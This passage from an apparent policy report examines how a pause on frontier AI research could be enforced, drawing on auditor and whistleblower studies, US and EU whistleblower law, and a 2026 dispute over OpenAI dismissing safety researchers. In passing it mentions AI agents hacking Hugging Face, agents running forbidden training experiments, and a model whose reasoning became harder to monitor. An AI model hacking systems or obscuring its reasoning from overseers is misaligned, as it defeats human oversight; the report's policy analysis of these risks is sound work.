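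The rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review.

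Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
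- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

The researchers also sent technicians to a sample of the plants under the old system, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Many of the reported values were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues.

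Under the new arrangement, the rate of false compliance reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest people.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants could no longer count on a false report to protect them.

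The trial is the strongest evidence here because the plants that got the new arrangement were chosen at random. Its main weakness is that it introduced four changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped separately, but that evidence is not randomized. A regulator who adopted only the random assignment of auditors, or only the central fund, might see a much smaller effect.

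### Applying the results to AI research

The researchers in all of these studies knew what to measure. The economists got their data on loans and capital largely from the banks' own filings, and the technicians in Gujarat took readings at the same places as the auditors. An AI company with a secret research project would leave it out of its filings, so if an economist compared inspected and uninspected AI companies by their declared work, both groups could appear to comply perfectly. The 25% reduction in troubled loans therefore cannot be converted into a probability of finding a hidden project.

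The banks also had less reason to hide, because most of the risky lending was legal and supervisors could discourage it gradually. A company that breaks a research pause is already doing something forbidden, and it might respond to a new inspector by moving the project instead of ending it. The studies do give reason to expect that inspectors would help keep permitted work from gradually approaching the limit, since this resembles a bank taking on more risk than its supervisor would like.

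The repeat checks in Gujarat would be fairly easy to adapt. Suppose that a company has to list and describe every computing job, and that a second team re-examines a random 20% of them. If the company has described ten jobs falsely, the chance that the team picks none of them is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

So the team would examine at least one of the ten about 89% of the time. But a job missing from the list could not be picked, so the regulator would need its own count of computing use to check whether the listed jobs account for all of it. The second team would also have to recognise a false description when it read the code, which is harder than measuring smoke.

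Random assignment would work less well with a handful of frontier companies than with 473 factories, because the same few assessors would keep meeting the same companies and might hope to work for one of them. Paying assessors from a central fund would still help, because a company could no longer replace a strict assessor with a more agreeable one.

An enforcer could also follow the thrift supervisors' 1986 example and occasionally send a large team from elsewhere to work alongside the residents. The visitors would have no friendships to protect and could examine more records in a few weeks than two or three residents could in a year. But they would have to arrive unannounced so that no one had time to delete records.

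## How often employees expose wrongdoing, and whether rewards and protection help

Economists have also studied how often employees expose wrongdoing, mostly using evidence from corporate fraud in the United States. Shareholders there almost always sue when a large fraud comes to light, which creates a public record. Two federal programmes also pay informants, so researchers can compare cases where an employee could expect a reward with cases where no reward was available.

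### Who exposed the large American frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that judges had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million and a few others that looked weak. This left 216 frauds, including Enron and WorldCom, which are described as alleged because nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything.

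For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first prompted the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, although the press called her the Enron whistleblower.

In about 30% of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the problem in the other 152.

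| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| The press | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

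Employees exposed 27 of the 216 cases, about one in eight, which was more than any other group. The true figure may be higher, since some employees may have secretly tipped off journalists who then got the credit. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees do well because they learn of fraud in their normal work, as one did at Northeast Utilities, the owner of Millstone, whereas the SEC has to look for it.

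These shares cannot serve as the reporting rate in the informant formula because they leave out employees who saw a fraud and kept quiet.

### Tips inside ordinary organisations

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys fraud investigators every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases. Internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%, and external audits uncovered at most 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases.

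The sample is far from random, because investigators chose whether to respond and each described only the largest case they had worked on since January 2024. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them. It accepted only cases where the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible, which excludes the best-hidden frauds.

The organisation was the victim in all these cases, so its leaders usually had good reason to welcome a tip. The survey is therefore a better guide to a research team that hides prohibited work from its own company than to a project that the company's leaders ordered.

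Frauds at organisations with a formal reporting channel ran for a median of 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at organisations without one. The channels may not have caused the difference, because organisations that set up a hotline probably have better controls in general. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted a year, about twice as long as those caught by surveillance or monitoring, and an AI team could do a great deal of prohibited research in that time.

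### What rewards do under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act allows a private person to sue a company on the federal government's behalf for defrauding the government. The lawsuit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the government recovers money, the person who sued receives 15% to 30% of it.

Health care companies receive much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely than most to qualify for a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in their sample and 14% of the others. With 27 employee cases in all, these percentages imply nine of 22 in health care and 18 of 130 elsewhere. The difference is statistically significant, but a few more or fewer employee cases in health care would change it considerably.

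The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for two other possible explanations. Employees in regulated industries might feel more responsible for public safety, and health care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. The researchers could not rule out everything else that sets health care apart, such as the professional duties of doctors and nurses.

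In health care, where rewards were available, employees exposed nine frauds for every 13 that others exposed. Elsewhere, they exposed 18 for every 112. If the others were equally alert in both settings, employees were about four times as likely to come forward in health care. A similar effect during a research pause would raise the assumed 2% reporting rate to 8%, and the chance of a report from a team of five within a year from 10% to 34%. This rough estimate is generous because it attributes the whole difference to money, but it suggests that rewards could partly make up for smaller teams.

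*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied the same law by comparing lawsuits filed where informants could expect larger rewards with those filed where they could expect smaller ones. Larger expected rewards brought more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a higher share of the lawsuits, and a higher share settled. Those shares should have fallen if money had mainly attracted people with weak claims.

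Rewards can be very large, but they take years to arrive. Three of the False Claims Act suits in Dyck and colleagues' sample had settled, paying the informants $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after five to ten years. People who reported other kinds of fraud had little prospect of payment. A former trainee at the energy company Dynegy offered his information to a short seller, a newspaper and the government and got nothing from any of them, though a lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract.

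### How the SEC pays informants

In 2010, Congress extended rewards to people who report violations of securities law. To qualify, an informant must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties and repayments of more than $1 million. The informant receives 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, and informants in the same case share that amount. They can remain anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip, but they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays.

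According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency normally pays the full 30% if the award would be $5 million or less and the informant did nothing wrong. Otherwise, it weighs how useful the information was and how much the informant helped. That year it reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long, and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. In a research pause, members of a covert team would have more reason to talk if taking part reduced an award without ruling it out.

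The SEC pays informants only after it has collected money. In one 2025 case, an informant identified key witnesses and documents, explained complicated transactions and saved the staff a good deal of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money by the time of its order.

The table covers fiscal years ending in September. Its figures come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), except the 2024 count of tips, which comes from the SEC's report for that year.

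| Fiscal year | Tips received | Awards granted | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 25,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The number of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards rose from 48 in 2025 to 65 in 2026. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) nevertheless says the agency has become more "stingy", but she writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and has an interest in larger awards.

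Few people who send a tip ever receive money. In the claims it decided in 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, a success rate of only about 15%. Comparing the 65 recipients with the 26,000 tips would be misleading, because an award usually comes years after the tip. An informant can earn an award only if the SEC brings a case, and the agency now brings fewer than half as many as in 2023. Awards have therefore become less likely, even though Congress has not changed the percentages.

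An AI employee would have to weigh a reward against everything that reporting might cost. Suppose that she sees a 10% chance of an award and expects it to be 20% of a $500 million fine. On average, reporting would bring her

0.10 × 0.20 × $500 million = $10 million.

An employee who would certainly lose her job, along with $15 million in unvested shares, would be better off saying nothing. Rewarding her with a fixed share of the fine also fails if the regulator's main penalty is to shut down a project, because there is then no money to share. A pause order could avoid this problem by setting minimum awards in advance and paying part of them as soon as investigators confirm a report.

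### Retaliation and the limits of legal protection

Ten of the 27 employees (37%) who exposed frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues concealed their identity, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 45%. Fourteen of the other 17 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many had to find work in another industry, and some moved to another town to escape harassment. Several said they would not do it again. Because these employees had decided that reporting was worth the risk, those who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

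Auditors who exposed a fraud suffered too. Half of them lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors at fraudulent companies who had not spoken up. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories wrote false reports. By contrast, none of the 17 journalists whose careers the researchers traced was demoted in the year after breaking a story, compared with 12% of colleagues in similar posts.

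The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation by publicly traded companies and required them to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that these protections affected whistleblowing by employees, but their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, and the comparison rests on few cases. Over the same period, however, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, after new standards and laws gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud and made them less dependent on managers.

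An employee claiming retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, part of the US Labor Department. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined several hundred decisions from the law's first three years and found that employees very rarely won, partly because officials interpreted its protections narrowly. Those protections have little value to an employee whose lawyer says that such claims rarely succeed.

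The SEC can also act against a company that tries to stop its employees from reporting, for example one that enforces a confidentiality agreement against them. It brought a record 11 such cases in fiscal 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. Because the SEC brings the case, the employee doesn't need the money and patience to fight one.

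A complaint may change a company's behaviour even if it doesn't help the employee who made it. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, compared companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the Labor Department to similar companies that had faced none. In the following two years, the accused companies misreported less and pursued less aggressive tax strategies relative to the others. The complaints may not explain the whole difference, because the accused companies may also have attracted attention from auditors or regulators. Wilde could also measure only what appeared in the companies' accounts. If an AI company responded to a complaint by hiding its research better, that would look like an improvement in a study of this kind.

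### Do rewards encourage false reports?

Offering millions of dollars could tempt people to invent or exaggerate breaches. If that happened often under the False Claims Act, health care companies should face more frivolous lawsuits than others. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of shareholder lawsuits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million was lower in health care. This is an indirect test because shareholders, not employees, file these suits. But larger rewards also did not lower the success rate of False Claims Act cases, and together the two findings suggest that the problem is manageable when an informant has to go through a court.

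Sending a tip to the SEC takes much less effort, and the results are worse. About 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 came from two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and, according to Mondaq, nearly 7,000 in 2023. Everyone else sent about 11,000 tips in each of those earlier years and 15,000 in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. A bar prevents them from collecting money, but it may not stop someone who sends thousands of tips with little hope of being paid.

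Whistleblowers' lawyers blame AI for a surge of tips, though they also expect some of these to produce strong cases, according to Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*. The surge does not yet show in the SEC's total number of tips for 2026, which was slightly lower than the year before.

The enforcer of a research pause could screen tips more easily than the SEC, which accepts them from anyone in the world about any company in its markets, because the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff. A channel could give priority to people who prove that they work at one of these companies, without making them give their names to anyone but a lawyer. But a false report, which mostly wastes staff time at the SEC, could do more damage if the regulator stopped a training run after every plausible accusation.

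### Do rewards weaken internal reporting?

Companies also object that employees will go straight to a regulator if it pays them, so managers never get the chance to correct a mistake. The SEC tries to avoid this by giving larger awards to people who use their company's internal system, although it does not require them to. It can also reduce an award if the informant interfered with that system, but did not do so in any case in 2025.

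Earlier SEC reports stated that most of the company insiders who won awards had first raised their concerns internally. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence covers only successful informants, and the SEC had an incentive to reward those who reported internally. Employees seem to turn first to people they know. In the ACFE survey, 32% of the whistleblowers who told a person instead of using a formal channel went to their direct supervisor, the largest group.

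If an AI company is unintentionally breaking an unclear rule, an internal report is probably the best outcome, because someone can correct the problem within days. But if the company's leaders are running a secret project, an internal report would alert them to delete records and show them who objected. Employees may not know which situation they are in, so requiring them to report internally before they can qualify for a reward would be dangerous in the most serious cases.

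### Why prohibited research may produce fewer reports

Fraud usually takes money from someone, who then has a reason to complain. In the ACFE survey, about a third of tips came from outside the organisation, mainly from customers and suppliers. Nobody outside an AI company loses money when it secretly improves a training method, and a customer who later receives a better model has no reason to object. A competitor might suspect cheating, but would find it hard to distinguish from permitted work done well.

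Financial trouble also tends to expose frauds, even when nobody reports them. A company that exaggerates its profits eventually runs short of cash, and many of the companies that exposed their own fraud in the study by Dyck and colleagues did so during a financial crisis or under new managers. Successful covert research instead strengthens the company and gives its leaders more money to keep people quiet.

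Most people also recognise fraud as wrong, but they may not see a banned experiment that way. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could report a manager who broke the law in a way that helped the firm and harmed the public. The researchers varied whether informants received money, whether others could express approval or disapproval of them, and how much the public knew about the harm.

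Money made participants considerably more likely to report and did little to displace their other motives. The prospect of public judgement encouraged reporting when the public was well aware of the harm, but participants reported less when the public was less aware. An experiment with small sums and strangers cannot reproduce the loss of a career or of friends. Still, the finding about public judgement is discouraging for a research pause, because the harm from a more efficient training method is uncertain, lies in the future and is difficult to explain. An employee who reports such a method might expect indifference from neighbours and anger from colleagues.

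Those colleagues may believe that the work is good, because it could cure diseases or because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. The employees who exposed corporate frauds often had more personal motives. In about six of the 17 cases with a named employee, Dyck and colleagues thought the employee wanted to avoid legal liability, and in five there was a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal. A government could create a fear of liability by making researchers personally liable for prohibited work and exempting the first to report it. It would have less influence over a small team of believers with valuable shares and no grievance. Rewards might work better on people outside the team, though they might have only a suspicion to report.

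## What an AI employee may report today, and at what cost

In the second month of a research pause, an engineer at a San Francisco AI company investigates why a cluster of chips is running slowly. She finds that a group of agents has been using it overnight for dozens of short experiments, each testing a change to the training method. The pause order forbids such experiments. She did not launch the agents and does not know who did. Several laws and one bill bear on whether she can report this without losing her job, and nearly all depend on whether the pause has made the experiments illegal.

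### California law

An AI employee's best protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, she can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the violation. She should therefore be protected if she reports to a resident inspector employed by the government, but probably not if she reports to an embedded evaluator from a private organisation.

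The law would protect her even if the experiments turned out to be permitted safety tests, as long as her mistake was reasonable. She would not have to show that the experiments were dangerous. If the company dismissed her and she could show that her report contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

All this assumes that the pause is legally binding. If the company had only promised to stop, as OpenAI did in August and September 2026, the experiments themselves would break no law, so she would have no violation to report.

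SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 to regulate developers of the most powerful models, adds a narrower protection that does not require a violation. It applies only to a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear whether an engineer who looks after computing clusters would qualify. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only some or all of the safety team.

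Even a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. AI agents that test training methods because a manager told them to are doing none of these things. If the agents had started the experiments on their own, the employee could argue that they were evading control, but would still have to connect this to harm on the scale the statute requires.

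SB 53 offers one way to report a breach of a voluntary pause. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and must follow the safety framework they publish. Under section 1102.5, any employee can report a breach of these duties. So if a company announced a pause as a safety measure and secretly continued the research, an employee could report the announcement as false or misleading, rather than the research itself.

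She might have to show that whoever made the announcement knew about them, since an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be harder to report a company for saying nothing than for lying. An employee who noticed that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October 2026, three weeks before it said so, might have had nothing to report, because the company had told the truth when it announced the pause.

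Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the informant every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It does not share a report with an officer or director whom the informant accuses. But the engineer does not know who approved the experiments, so she cannot accuse anyone, and her report could go to the person responsible.

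LawAI also points out that an employee may use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. Someone who meets only the good-faith test could lose her job if the company worked out who she was, and have no claim under SB 53.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Neither fine would worry a large AI company, but a lawsuit might. An employee can sue for damages and a court order, and if she wins, she can also recover her lawyers' fees, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

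### Trade secrets and European law

The logs the engineer found are probably trade secrets, and the company could threaten to sue her for handing them over. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives her immunity under trade-secret law if she discloses them in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection, too, therefore depends on the pause having legal force. It does not cover disclosure to a journalist, a private evaluator or an inspector sent by a foreign government. It also does not excuse opening files without authorization, so she would be safer describing what she came across than searching for more.

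In the European Union, an AI employee could report to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, the office opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous messages. From August 2026, Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The informant needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can go directly to the authorities, but she can go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

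This would not help her much. The AI Act regulates models that companies put on the market and largely exempts research and development before that point, so secret experiments with a training method would not normally breach it. Her claim would also depend on the courts of an EU country, which have little power over a San Francisco employer's decision to fire a local employee. If the EU added a research pause to the AI Act, an engineer in a Paris or Dublin office would be better protected than her Californian colleagues, especially if she worked there as a contractor.

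### The bill in Congress

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. It would protect people who report violations of federal law on AI, or who report that a company failed to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or left its technology open to theft.

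The federal test of danger is easier to meet than California's because it has no threshold of 50 casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal employees have had the same standard for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. But the engineer would still find the test difficult to meet under a voluntary pause. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) supports the bill but says it would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. The harm from a more efficient training method is an example. If a federal law had imposed the pause, she could report the violation without having to show that it was dangerous.

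Under the bill, an AI employee could report to the appropriate government officials or inside the company, but not to the media or a watchdog group. No contract could waive her rights, which matters because AI companies use broad confidentiality agreements. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that the bill would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration and would entitle a successful claimant to double back pay. The bill does not offer whistleblowers rewards.

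In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them.

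In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds protection for contractors, although under The Legal 500's interpretation the original bill already covers them.

Congress may override part of SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would set federal rules for the most powerful models, and that its sponsors' wider package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress removed California's ban on false safety statements without passing an equivalent, the engineer would lose her one way to report a company that broke a voluntary pause.

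### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke it, risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. According to AIWI, this appears to have been common practice since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed.

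Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. The shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause, but Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard agreement and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

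On 4 June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, set up anonymous reporting, tolerate open criticism and not retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A binding pause would remove that difficulty for prohibited research, though not for other dangers.

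AIWI says that, as of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and only Anthropic had stated explicitly that its confidentiality agreements could not stop employees from reporting safety problems.

AIWI also collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders at technology companies raised concerns anonymously, and found that all the insiders had gone to journalists. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill treats journalists as protected recipients. The sample exaggerates how often insiders choose the press, since a confidential report to California's attorney general would not appear in it. Still, these people accepted a legal risk they could have avoided by going to an official, perhaps because they did not expect an official to do anything. LawAI raises a similar doubt, because the attorney general has no clear mandate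 to act on a danger that breaks no law.

Anonymity may not last either. In one of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security staff had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaks with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had access to the information. The engineer's company could do something similar with its access logs. If only four people had looked at that cluster in the past week, the company could soon identify her even if she left her name off the report.

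### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were all safety researchers who had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the organisation that investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

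The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information described a technique in OpenAI's newest model that made its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

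OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three have described. It has not said publicly what the breach was. The company said the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them, in a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

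Korbak says that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to preserve that monitoring, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed the company's secrets. He and the other two deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, Balesni believes the company dismissed the three researchers for putting safety before its short-term interests.

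Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect. Or it may have used a confidentiality rule to remove three critics. The company had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the real reason he was fired was that he took security concerns to the board.

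The three researchers would have trouble using the laws described above even if their account is accurate. As safety researchers, they were probably covered employees under SB 53, but no law prohibits a model whose reasoning is hard to read. To win protection for their internal warnings, they would have to connect that hard-to-read reasoning to a catastrophic risk. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt fall outside both California provisions because neither is a government agency.

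For an enforcer, the effect on other employees matters more than who was right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, since nobody outside the investigation knows which conversation crossed the line. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the three researchers' letter urging OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

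### What reporting would cost the engineer

Suppose that the engineer has $5 million in shares that she would lose if the company dismissed her. OpenAI's promise of 2024 would not protect all of this, because it covers only vested shares, and employees usually forfeit the rest when they leave. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would pay her anything for a report. But suppose that a pause law copied the SEC's most generous rate and paid her 30% of any penalty. If it also copied SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, she would receive

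0.30 × $1 million = $300,000.

With a penalty of $100 million, she would receive

0.30 × $100 million = $30 million.

The first award would replace 6% of her shares. Even if she were certain to get it, reporting would pay only if she thought the chance of losing her shares was below 6%. The second is six times what she stands to lose, but she has to allow for the chance of getting nothing. If q is the probability of an award of size A, and s is the probability that she loses shares worth E, reporting pays on average when

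q × A > s × E.

If an employee were certain to be dismissed for reporting, she would need at least a 17% chance of receiving the $30 million award to break even. Only about 15% of award claims to the SEC succeeded in fiscal 2025, so even a $100 million penalty might not make reporting worth the financial risk.

The averages also overstate how attractive the gamble would be to the engineer. Kokotajlo's shares were 85% of his family's wealth. If $5 million were 85% of the engineer's wealth, losing it would leave her with less than $900,000. Economists often model caution about such losses by assuming people value each doubling of their wealth equally. On that assumption, she would need about a 53% chance of the $30 million to take the gamble.

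Good legal protection would change this calculation as much as a larger award would. If it cut the chance of losing her shares from 100% to 20%, the average loss would fall to $1 million, and a one-in-30 chance of the $30 million award would cover it. Without protection, the award would have to be $150 million to cover her loss. Even with protection, the $300,000 award would be worth less than the average loss.

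### What a pause law would need

The simplest improvement would be a law stating that prohibited research is a violation under every whistleblower statute, regardless of who ordered the pause or in what form. Without it, an employee's lawyer might spend months arguing about whether an emergency order counts as law. The law should also protect an employee who reasonably misreads the boundary between permitted and prohibited work.

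Awards should not depend on the size of a fine, since a regulator may stop a project without fining anyone. A levy on AI companies could instead fund a fixed award for each report that inspectors confirm. Since the engineer can tell inspectors which cluster to examine, they might have an even chance of confirming what she saw. An award of $10 million would then cover the full $5 million on average. Someone with most of her wealth in the company would be more cautious, so the award would have to be much larger, or the law would have to require the company to keep her shares vesting during the case.

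She also needs to be able to talk to an inspector without asking permission. The law could allow any conversation with an inspector, even if company policy forbids it, and bar the company from searching her phone or questioning her to find out what she said. It would have to name private evaluators and foreign inspectors if the government relied on them, because existing laws mostly protect reports to American officials. Inspectors could also interview staff in rotation, so that meeting with an inspector would not identify someone as an informant.

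Finally, the law should cover contractors. California legislators removed them from SB 53, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers. LawAI thinks some long-term, full-time contractors might persuade a court to treat them as employees, but few people would risk their livelihood on that. If a pause law had the same gap, a company could staff a covert project with contractors, so the people who knew most about the project would have less protection than employees if they reported it.

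## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators into their offices. These outside assessors work inside a company with its agreement and without the powers of a government official. No law required either company to admit them, so the terms of their access suggest how much a frontier company will show an outsider voluntarily.

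### From the pledges to the negotiations

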